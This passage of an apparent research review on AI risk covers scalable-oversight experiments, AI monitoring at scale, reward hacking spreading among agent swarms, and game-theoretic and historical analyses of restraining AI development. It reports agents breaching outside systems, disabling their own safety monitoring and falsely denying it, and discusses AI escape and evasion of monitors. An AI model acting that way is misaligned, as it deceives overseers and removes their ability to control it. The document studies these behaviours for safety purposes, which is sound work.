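Outsiders can recalculate trends in public benchmark scores, but they can check very little else. Jaffe and Sherburn describe their method in detail but keep the problems secret so that no model can train on the answers. Epoch's grades depend on its own staff's judgement. Google DeepMind's index and the records behind Anthropic's 26% are internal to the companies. METR is independent and saw Anthropic's data, but readers have to trust its account of the redacted evidence. Anthropic has said it will let outside evaluators monitor measures such as the 26%.

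Access to private data has already changed what outsiders know. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than double. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. This mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold.

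### Weak overseers and strong systems

The faster AI improves, the more likely people are to rely on weaker, trusted systems to oversee stronger ones. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how well this works in four games between language models, in which one side acts as the overseer and the other tries to defeat it.

Researchers played models of different strengths against each other and rated each model in each role on the Elo scale used in chess. They then fitted lines relating these ratings to the models' general ability, taken from a public ranking. They used the lines to calculate how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points above the overseer in general ability, a gap that gives the stronger player ten-to-one odds in chess.

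| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success rate at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two opposing debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Help a group find the one hidden opponent among them | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

A judge guessing at random in Debate would be right half the time, so even the best result is barely better than chance. These rates already assume a chain of oversight, in which each system checks a slightly stronger one, with the number of links chosen to give the best odds. The rates fall further as the gap grows.

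The games are simplified, and the models misbehaved only because the researchers told them to. In a different test, METR found that a monitor's accuracy in spotting an agent's hidden side task also depended on the relative strength of the two models. So for present systems, a large gap in ability seems to make oversight harder. Applying the success rates to ASI assumes that the fitted lines continue far beyond the models tested, and that the best trusted overseer will be at least 400 points behind. Developers could avoid that gap by holding a new system back until they had a stronger overseer they trusted.

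### Oversight on a large scale

In August, more than 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic simultaneously, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic стверджує, що Клод керує 26% її досліджень та розробок* (Сизов, 2026). No staff could read everything that many agents do, so other AI systems do most of the monitoring. IT之家 reports that one system checks actions before agents carry them out. In August it checked more than a billion actions and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 20,000. Another system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 conversations a week, and the 50 or so most serious go to a person.

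*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI R&D needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen the gap by producing more work to check, or narrow it by providing better tools for checking. Anthropic's figures show that people see about one in 2,000 of the flagged conversations, but they don't include how many harmful actions the monitors missed. A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitors miss many harmful actions.

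Monitoring agents one at a time can also miss what they learn from each other. Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026) covers 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means getting a good score by cheating instead of doing the task. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to stop other agents from cheating, and agents that had learned to cheat also did so in new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

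Vaid's results are a problem for plans in which many AIs check each other's work, because those plans need the checkers not to copy the cheating they see. The results are less informative about superintelligence. Present agents may copy a cheat because they think it shows what the user will accept, and a more capable agent might understand better that the user would object. The danger would carry over to superintelligence if more capable agents copied each other just as readily and were also better at hiding it.

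### OpenAI's incidents

Agents have also misbehaved outside experiments. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases involving its agents, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). In June, one agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

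OpenAI has paused training more than once in response to such problems. Сизов reports that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR later published an independent investigation of the incident. OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the changes that followed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, the company's strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

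On 20 October, soon after the pause, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that the company thought the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

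### Early warnings or early successes

OpenAI found these failures, stopped training and strengthened its safeguards, and the known damage was small. An optimist can see this as the kind of learning from failure that LeCun expects to make AI safe. A pessimist can reply that systems far weaker than an ASI have already broken into other organisations' computers, weakened the monitoring meant to catch them and lied about it. Australia's government also learned of the Medicare breach only months later, and the published cases include only failures that somebody noticed.

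The share of staged misbehaviour that monitors catch would be a more useful measure here than the number of incidents, which rises both when agents behave worse and when companies get better at catching them. METR has staged attacks on the internal monitoring systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic to look for weaknesses. If companies repeated such tests with each new generation of models, a steady or rising share would support the optimists, while a falling one would suggest that the models were improving faster than the monitoring.

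Even a good record on such tests would be weaker evidence of how an ASI would behave, because an ASI might recognise a test and behave well until it was over. People can also learn from a failure only if they can still stop the system afterwards, as they could in every case OpenAI has published. OpenAI's 35-second halt works on jobs that the company itself is running, so it would not stop a system that had already copied itself to computers elsewhere.

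## Models and laboratory games: deciding and agreeing when the danger is uncertain

Governments have to decide whether to restrain AI before anyone can show how an ASI would behave. The simplest model of that decision has a single decision-maker, such as a world government, who compares the expected gain from restraint with its expected cost over some period. It needs six numbers:

- p, the chance that developers could build ASI within the period
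- q, the chance that nobody could control it if they did
- e, the chance that restraint works
- L, the loss if someone builds an uncontrollable ASI
- C, the cost of restraint to ordinary AI
- B, the benefit that people lose by having to wait for a controllable ASI

Restraint pays if:

e × p × q × L > C + p × (1 − q) × B

The left side is the catastrophe that restraint can be expected to prevent. On the right side, the loss to ordinary AI is certain, but the loss from delay arises only if ASI is both feasible and controllable.

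Suppose e is 0.3, q is 0.2, L is 1,000, C is 10 and B is 40. Only the ratios between L, C and B matter. If p is 0.5, the left side is 30 and the right side is 26, so restraint is worthwhile. If p is 0.1, the left side is 6 and the right side is 13.2, so it isn't. Two people who agree about everything except how likely ASI is to be feasible within the period can therefore disagree about restraint.

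At a p of 0.5 the margin is so thin that a modest disagreement about any of the six numbers reverses the verdict:

| Quantity | Value in the example | Restraint stops paying if it is |
|---|---|---|
| p, feasible | 0.5 | below 0.36 |
| q, uncontrollable | 0.2 | below 0.18 |
| e, restraint works | 0.3 | below 0.26 |
| L, loss | 1,000 | below 867 |
| C, cost to ordinary AI | 10 | above 14 |
| B, benefit delayed | 40 | above 50 |

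A higher p raises both sides of the inequality. With the other numbers unchanged, it strengthens the case for restraint only if q is above about 0.12. Below that, the more likely ASI is, the more people lose by waiting for it. News of faster progress can therefore widen the disagreement between optimists and pessimists about control, even if both believe the news.

The formula somewhat understates the case for restraint, because it counts the full harm of delay even when restraint fails and someone builds ASI anyway, in which case the world as a whole hasn't had to wait. Multiplying B by e corrects this, and restraint is then worthwhile whenever p is above 0.20, instead of 0.36. But a country that held back while others went ahead might still lose its share of the benefits, so the original formula may suit a single country better. The formula also overstates the case for restraint in one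 respect, because a temporary measure may only postpone the loss.

### Tiny chances and vast losses

If L is large enough, the inequality favours restraint at almost any probability. With L at ten million, p at 0.001 and q at 0.01, the left side is again 30 and the right side is about 10, although the chance of catastrophe is only one in 100,000. Counting all the people who might ever live can easily produce a loss that large. In 2009 Bostrom made fun of this kind of reasoning with a story in which an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises him an enormous reward the next day. If Pascal doubts the promise, the mugger can make up for it by promising more.

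Nobody can estimate such small probabilities reliably. If the true chance of catastrophe is one in ten million, the left side is 0.3 instead of 30, and changing the wording of a question about AI risk has shifted people's answers by much more than this factor of 100. The same reasoning can support the opposite policy. The blogger wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk. If a permanent halt left humanity without the means to survive some later disaster, the halt would also carry a small chance of a vast loss, and we would have no sensible way to compare the two risks.

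These objections are strongest when the chance is tiny. The median LEAP expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century between 2% and 10%, depending on how fast AI progresses, and people routinely insure against smaller risks. The case for acting also doesn't depend on counting trillions of future people. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from what people already pay to avoid ordinary risks of death. By that measure, avoiding a 1% risk of dying is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger falls within the next two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year to reduce it could be justified, provided the spending works well enough. In most versions of Jones's model, at least 1% of GDP a year is worth spending even if future generations count for nothing.

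Jones's calculation concerns spending on safety, which is easier to justify than giving up ASI. It also depends on how effective the spending is, and there is little evidence about that.

### The value of waiting

A government can also hold back for now and decide later. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this kind of choice for land that a developer could build on or leave wild. Building is irreversible, but someone who leaves the land alone can still build next year. If people expect to learn more about what the wild land is worth, waiting has an extra value, called option value, because it lets them use what they learn. This value exists even for people who don't mind taking risks.

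Suppose a controllable ASI would be worth 400 today and 360 after a ten-year wait, and the other numbers stay the same. ASI is certainly feasible, and there is a 20% chance that it is uncontrollable and causes a loss of 1,000.

| Policy | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 0.8 × 400 − 0.2 × 1,000 | 120 |
| Wait, find out whether ASI is controllable, and build only if it is | 0.8 × 360 | 288 |
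| Wait, learn nothing, and build anyway | 0.8 × 360 − 0.2 × 1,000 | 88 |

In this example, building now is better than never building, but waiting is better still if it reveals the answer. If it reveals nothing, waiting loses 32. A 16% chance of learning the answer would be enough to justify the wait.

For a pause to help, people have to learn enough before the irreversible step and be able to resume development afterwards. But wolajacy doubts they could resume, arguing that investment in AI depends on momentum, so a pause would probably scare off investors and lead to a long AI winter. Even so, a long delay is easier to reverse than extinction.

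In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) argues that several of the most basic disputes about AI are unresolved, and he expects them to stay that way until it is too late to change course. For this reason Irving, who helped to invent AI debate and was later chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, though he doesn't claim that this figure is precise. He thinks the next two to ten years will decide the outcome, so he wants to pause AI development now.

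Irving's argument is a good reply to anyone who would put off restraint until the evidence is clearer. A government can wait to regulate without losing options only while ASI is still some way off. But if the disputes are so hard to settle, they might still be unsettled when the pause ends. A pause gives safety researchers more time, but it also limits them to studying existing systems, and some questions about control may be unanswerable until more capable systems exist. The case for a pause is stronger if researchers can say beforehand what they expect to learn during it and what result would end it.

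### Resilience or non-proliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor reject most of this way of deciding. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that estimates of existential risk are too unreliable to guide policy, and that governments should prefer measures that would help no matter which view of AI turns out to be right. They contrast non-proliferation, which limits who can build or obtain powerful AI, with resilience, which prepares society to absorb harm and recover from it. Resilience measures include better cyber defences, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

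Narayanan and Kapoor also have practical objections to non-proliferation. The knowledge needed to build powerful models is widespread and the cost keeps falling, so the rules would become harder to enforce. If the rules did work, they would leave AI in the hands of a few companies, and a failure at any of them could affect everyone. In terms of the inequality, Narayanan and Kapoor think e is low and C is high.

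Resilience lowers L instead. In the first example, the expected loss without restraint is 100 (0.5 × 0.2 × 1,000), so measures that reduced L by a tenth would be worth 10. They would also reduce harm from weaker systems, and that part of their value doesn't depend on p. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to fund research that reduces the uncertainty, on the assumption that AI's effects will spread slowly enough for people to learn from them.

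Irving's argument contradicts that assumption. Society can recover from a cyberattack but not from extinction, and if an ASI could overpower every defence, resilience would hardly reduce L. The two approaches can often be combined, since few people who favour restraint object to better cyber defences. They conflict over measures such as publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), which gives defenders better tools but means the model can never be recalled.

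### Races in which information is dangerous

A world government could choose the better policy, but several companies or countries that fear one another might not be able to. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built the model that most later work on AI races starts from. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winning team's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

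A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 minus its enmity if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is therefore as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own safety level.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. Suppose a team cuts its safety level, s, by a small amount. This raises its chance of winning in proportion to 1/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × enmity. But the cut also adds a risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when:

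s = μ ÷ (enmity × n), up to a maximum of 1

Teams therefore take more care when skill matters more than cutting corners (a high μ), when they mind losing less, and when they have fewer rivals. The formulas for the other cases are longer, but they give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | μ | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
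| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, the danger is lowest when teams don't know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that doesn't know its own strength might be the favourite, so it has something to lose by taking risks. A team that knows it is weak can expect to win only if its rivals are weaker still, so it cuts its safety to improve its chances. When all capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. The leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, so if the enmity is 1, a team that leads by 0.2 accepts an 80% chance of disaster. Safety can't rise above 100% however large the lead, which limits how much the safer races can offset the close ones.

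In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research was close to their model's state of ignorance, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Companies today know much more about what they will gain from extra computing power, and in the model that knowledge makes the race more dangerous.

The model assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. In their model of two states, k is a state's capability minus its safety, and:

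Chance that state 1 wins = exp(m × k₁) ÷ (exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂))

The parameter m is called the decisiveness of the race. If one state leads by 0.1, it wins 52% of the time when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 99% when m is 50. In a more decisive race, a small cut in safety raises a state's chance of winning by more, so the risk of disaster is generally higher.

Luck also changes the effect of information. A race in which neither state knows either side's capability is still at least as safe as one in which each knows only its own. But in the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with an enmity of 0.9, making both capabilities public is more dangerous than keeping them private only when m is above 6. In less decisive races, public knowledge is safer because states that discover a wide gap compete less hard.

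They illustrate this with the race for long-range missiles. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal and the US Air Force believed the United States was far behind, so the country built missiles quickly. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The early history of the atomic bomb fits the point about decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. As the estimates narrowed, the United States invested heavily and the research became secret. But war had also broken out, so the narrowing estimates don't fully explain the change.

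Doubt about whether ASI is feasible therefore weakens a single decision-maker's case for restraint by lowering p, but it also makes rivals less willing to take risks for a prize they may never win.

### When rivals would rather stop together

A race can continue even if every competitor would prefer that all of them stopped. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a moratorium would be in a country's own interest. In their model, two states each choose to pause, which is safe, or to race, which brings a 15% risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends on the gap between the states, the winner's advantage, the uncertainty about reaching superintelligence and, most of all, how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the value of winning.

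A stripped-down version of their game shows why that comparison matters so much. Suppose that the two states are equally capable, that a state racing alone always wins, and that a safe defeat is worth nothing. One state's expected payoffs are then:

| What the states do | If a catastrophe costs 1 | If a catastrophe costs 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Only this state races | 0.70 | 0.25 |
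| Both race | 0.28 | −0.18 |
| Only the rival races | −0.15 | −0.60 |

If the harm from a catastrophe is set at 1, the two states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would do better if both paused. If the harm is set at 4, each state prefers to pause as long as the other does too, and a moratorium can hold without punishment. The threshold is about 2.3. But racing is still the best reply to a rival that races, because a catastrophe would hurt both states whoever caused it. Fear of catastrophe can therefore sustain a moratorium only if each state trusts the other to pause.

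In some cases in the full model, only the leading state wants to pause, while the one behind sees a chance to overtake it. Greater uncertainty about whether ASI is possible also widens the range of conditions in which pausing makes sense, much as lower decisiveness does in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments and the public increasingly see ASI as dangerous, which would make a moratorium more likely. Two of them, including Aguirre, work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium. Their evidence is mostly open letters and opinion polls, which don't show how a government would weigh catastrophe against defeat.

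Other models give less reason for hope. Under standard theory, investors should delay when a project is very uncertain, but Tan, in *The Suicide Region*, notes that the United States and China are speeding up even though both acknowledge that AGI could fail catastrophically. Tan explains this as a race to act first, in which fear of the rival cancels out the value of waiting. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that once the market exceeds a critical size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. They also find that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed.

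Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two AI firms that can watch each other and change their pace of development at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and there is no danger as long as neither firm's AI gets ahead of it. If either does, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If the risk is low, the only equilibrium is a race. If it is high, the firms keep pace with safety research without any government telling them to. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

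Firms may accept a risk that is far too high for everyone else. Suppose that two equally advanced firms' profits grow by 20% a year if both race and by 10% if both keep to the speed of safety research, and that racing brings a constant yearly risk of disaster. The firms do better if both race unless that risk is above 10% a year. They accept this much risk because the model includes only their lost profits, not the harm to other people. Firms that cared about the wider harm, or had to pay for it, would slow down at a lower level of risk.

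Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder. A firm that can hide its progress for a while has more to gain by cheating, because it can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk would stop if and only if their rivals stopped, and poor monitoring turns the race into a war of attrition. Armstrong and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about information, but their teams choose a safety level once and can't respond to what the others do. Knowing a rival's strength is dangerous if the only possible response is to cut corners. But a promise of restraint is of little use unless rivals can check whether it has been kept. Inspectors could therefore do most good by verifying that companies keep to agreed limits, without revealing exactly how close the race is.

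### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Economists have studied a related problem in experiments with volunteers. Each country gains by leaving cuts in greenhouse gas emissions to others. A known tipping point changes this, because a country that fails to do its share may cause the disaster. According to the economist Barrett, the threat of catastrophe then enforces an agreement to avoid it.

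Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, turned this into a game for groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to 20 chips to a common total, ten costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Each contributed chip earned every member of the group €0.05, but every member lost €15 if the total fell short of a threshold. Before choosing, players could propose a target and make a non-binding pledge to contribute.

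When the threshold was 150 chips, a fair share was ten cheap chips and five expensive ones, which cost a player €6 and helped to save €15. A player who expected the others to contribute just enough would gain by doing the same, since a single missing chip would trigger the loss. Groups cooperated well, and they also cooperated when they knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20.

Cooperation collapsed when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. Within that range, each extra chip lowered the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to the player who contributed it. Contributing an expensive chip cost a player €1 and brought that player only €0.20 in value, including the €0.05 return. The group as a whole gained €2 in value, so the players again faced a prisoner's dilemma.

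This reasoning also predicts how much uncertainty would prevent cooperation. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range of w chips, one more chip is worth €15/w + €0.05 to the person who gives it. That exceeds €1 only if w is less than about 16, so cooperation should be possible with a range of 145 to 155 but not with a range of 140 to 160. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested groups on either side of this limit, and the results strongly supported the prediction.

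*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews these experiments and reports that groups cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when the damage has no threshold at all. Cooperation suffers most when players don't know how likely the threshold is to lie at any given point. It improves when some players show early on that they are willing to contribute.

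### From climate to AI

For AI, the threshold would be the level of capability at which people lose control. Nobody knows where it is, and experts disagree on the odds, so AI resembles the version of the game in which cooperation fails most badly. If the results carry over, learning where the danger begins would help governments agree more than learning how bad the catastrophe would be. Whether an uncontrolled ASI would kill everyone or only take power from them matters a great deal, but governments might be able to agree on restraint without settling it.

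A treaty could set its own limit, such as a cap on the computing power used to train a model, and everyone would know where it was. But a country could exceed that limit without causing a disaster, so governments would have to enforce it themselves rather than rely on the danger to deter violations.

AI also differs from the climate game in ways that make restraint harder. In the game, only the total matters, so generous players can make up for a selfish one, but restraint by other countries can't make up for one that builds an uncontrollable ASI. A player who holds back an expensive chip saves €1, whereas a country that breaks an AI agreement might expect to dominate its rivals. The players also all knew that the threshold existed, while many people doubt that AI has one.

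Other differences between the experiments and AI governance make cooperation easier. Only a few companies and countries can build the most advanced systems at present. They can watch each other and retaliate for years, whereas Barrett and Dannenberg's players made one final choice. Governments also have much more to lose than €15. The experiments are good evidence that uncertainty about a threshold weakens cooperation, but they can't show how likely an AI agreement is to succeed.

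### A race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 338 people online to play in pairs as companies racing to develop a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two split the prize if they were level.

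A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the maximum risk for the player's group (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe.

The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that people who disliked risk would play more safely in general. The results supported neither prediction. Unsafe play was common even at 90%, which the rules help to explain. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays Safe. A player who also plays Safe throughout ties and earns 59 points. A player who chooses Unsafe once wins the whole prize with only a 10% chance of a setback, and earns about 99 points on average.

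The researchers then looked for other patterns. When the two players were level and a player had just chosen Safe, that player's odds of switching to Unsafe were almost twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both had just chosen Safe, players who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe, but this was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the pattern weakened or reversed. The researchers found all this after their original predictions had failed, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it.

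If the response to a rival's choices is real, it supports the idea that one company's recklessness can spread to others that would rather be careful. Theoretical results on competitors who fall behind are more mixed. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of risky technology races between states, a state that has fallen behind a moderately hostile rival uses the risky technology only if it catches up.

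Role-playing games allow far more realistic choices but offer less control. In *Intelligence Rising*, players make decisions about the development and politics of advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that running the game made its facilitators alternate between optimism and pessimism about the outcome. Such games can reveal moves that a formal model leaves out, but researchers cannot use them to estimate how often a real race would end badly.

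In Fernández Domingos and Han's game, players risked only their own earnings. A closer test of the problem with ASI would let one player's Unsafe choices wipe out both players' earnings, at a point neither knew in advance. It would also let the players make agreements and pay to check whether the other was complying.

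## Historical attempts to steer or restrain a technology

Governments, companies and scientists have often tried to speed up a technology, slow it down or stop it. According to technological determinism, such efforts make little difference, because people will eventually build whatever they can. One example is Vinge's belief that the singularity would come, whatever the route.

David Collingridge described a different obstacle in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Morozov (2012), in *The Collingridge Dilemma*, summarises it as a trade-off between knowing a technology's effects and being able to influence its course. While a technology is new, people can change it fairly easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that many effects become clear only after people have built the technology into products and used it widely. By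 then, businesses and everyday habits depend on it.

Genus and Stirling (2018) found in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that many writers cite this dilemma without engaging closely with Collingridge's work. Collingridge saw some hope of controlling technology. He recommended making decisions that are easy to correct, choosing systems that are easy to control and keeping other options open, and he accepted that this flexibility is expensive. A country with several kinds of power station, for example, may pay more for electricity, but it can close one kind if it proves dangerous.

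Determinism is hard to refute, because its defenders can always reply that a technology nobody has built will arrive later. *Are technologies inevitable* gives considerations on both sides. Against determinism, the range of possible technologies is probably enormous, people explore it haphazardly, and whatever gets an early lead tends to keep it. But the useful technologies may be few, and inventors may be able to reach them by many routes. For ASI, a delay of several decades could matter a great deal even if determinism is right.

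### Steering the course of computing

The semiconductor industry worked together to sustain Moore's law. From 1992, American chipmakers, later joined by companies in Europe and Asia, published a shared roadmap for future chips. Each new generation needed better lithography, materials and testing equipment at the same time, and the roadmap set out what suppliers needed to have ready and when. Companies then competed to beat the dates. The 1994 edition scheduled chips with 180-nanometre features for 2001, and the 1997 edition brought the date forward to 1999.

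Moore's law was therefore a target as well as a trend. But planning could not remove physical limits, and around 2005 overheating stopped the rapid rise in processors' clock speeds. Every company that followed the roadmap also expected to gain from it, an advantage that efforts to restrain a technology usually lack.

In 1982 Japan's government tried to choose a direction for computing by launching the Fifth Generation project, which spent about 54 billion yen over ten years. The engineers wanted computers with many processors that would reason logically from stored knowledge and understand ordinary language. The government committed itself to this design before anyone could know which design would succeed. The engineers built working machines, but standard computers improved so quickly that few customers wanted specialized ones, and AI research later turned from hand-written rules to learning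 from data.

The project had more effect on Japan's rivals. The US defence research agency DARPA started a ten-year programme called Strategic Computing in 1983, partly out of fear of falling behind. AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas writes in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that DARPA gave up its plan for "machines that think" in the early 1990s and moved the money to more practical computing. Maas also suggests that early funding for rule-based AI may have delayed neural networks by decades. If so, funding decisions affected when today's AI arrived, though nobody intended the delay.

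### Export controls on code and chips

In the early 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition and generally limited exported software to 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, used his institute's computers for eight days to find the key to a message encrypted by the export version of Netscape's browser.

Stronger encryption was already available abroad, because the mathematics was public and copying a program cost almost nothing. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP spread overseas in 1991. Supporters later exported the source code of a new version as printed books, which US export rules did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. The US government dropped most of its export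 limits in January 2000.

The export controls did delay the everyday use of strong encryption outside the United States, but they also weakened security long after they ended. In 2015, security researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak export keys, so attackers could read supposedly secure traffic.

Advanced chips are easier to control than code because very few companies can make them and they can't be downloaded. Since 2019 the Dutch government has prevented ASML from selling its most advanced lithography machines to China. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of leading AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

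The effects have been real but limited. Nvidia responded with the H800, a chip designed to stay just within the rules. The US government banned its sale to China a year later, but the Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, which came close to the best American models of late 2024. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 restricted chips into China in 2024, though the number could be from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. China's own production was small. A US official estimated that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025, when Nvidia was selling millions.

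In January 2026 Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. At the pace METR reported in November, the time horizon doubles almost twice in seven months. But nobody knows how large the gap would have been without the controls.

These controls are meant to keep China behind, and they don't slow AI development in the United States. They also give China a strong reason to build its own supply chain. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of the kind of lithography machine that ASML can't sell to China, though the prototype had not yet produced working chips. That same month President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a much more powerful chip than the rules had allowed, to approved Chinese customers. Miotti's treaty would depend on the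 same chokepoints, and governments could weaken them through commercial rivalry before they agree on any treaty.

### Restraint before the science was settled

Scientists and governments have also tried to restrain technologies whose dangers they did not yet understand.

| Case | What was uncertain | Who had to agree | Could others see a breach? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy about nuclear fission, 1939–40 | Whether a chain reaction was possible, and how much uranium a bomb would need | A few dozen physicists in several countries | Yes, because a breach was a publication | The first attempt failed within months; wartime secrecy worked better |
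| Moratorium on some genetic engineering, 1974–75 | Whether modified bacteria could spread disease | Molecular biologists, mostly on public grants | Often, through publications and funders | The pause lasted until scientists agreed on safety rules |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Whether other states would keep secret programmes | Governments | Rarely, because the treaty had no inspections | The Soviet Union expanded its programme in secret |
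| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | How much damage CFCs, used in refrigerators and spray cans, did to the ozone layer | First the main producing countries, then all | Yes, by measuring the air | Countries phased out almost all production |
| Heritable genome editing, from 2015 | Whether editing embryos was safe, and its effects on later generations | Scientists, clinics and governments | Rarely, unless someone involved spoke up | A scientist in China broke the norm by 2018 |

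Early in 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to keep their fission results secret. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris declined, and in April it published evidence that each fission released enough neutrons to make a chain reaction likely. Within days, German scientists wrote to their government about nuclear explosives. In 1940, American physicists began to withhold papers more systematically, and Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish his finding that pure graphite could help sustain a chain reaction. German researchers tested graphite that was probably impure, rejected it and relied on scarce heavy water, though historians disagree about how much this slowed them.

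Secrecy about fission research also revealed information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. The American physicists were trying to keep the bomb from Germany, and many went on to build it, so the case shows more about the difficulty of slowing a rival than about the difficulty of giving up a technology.

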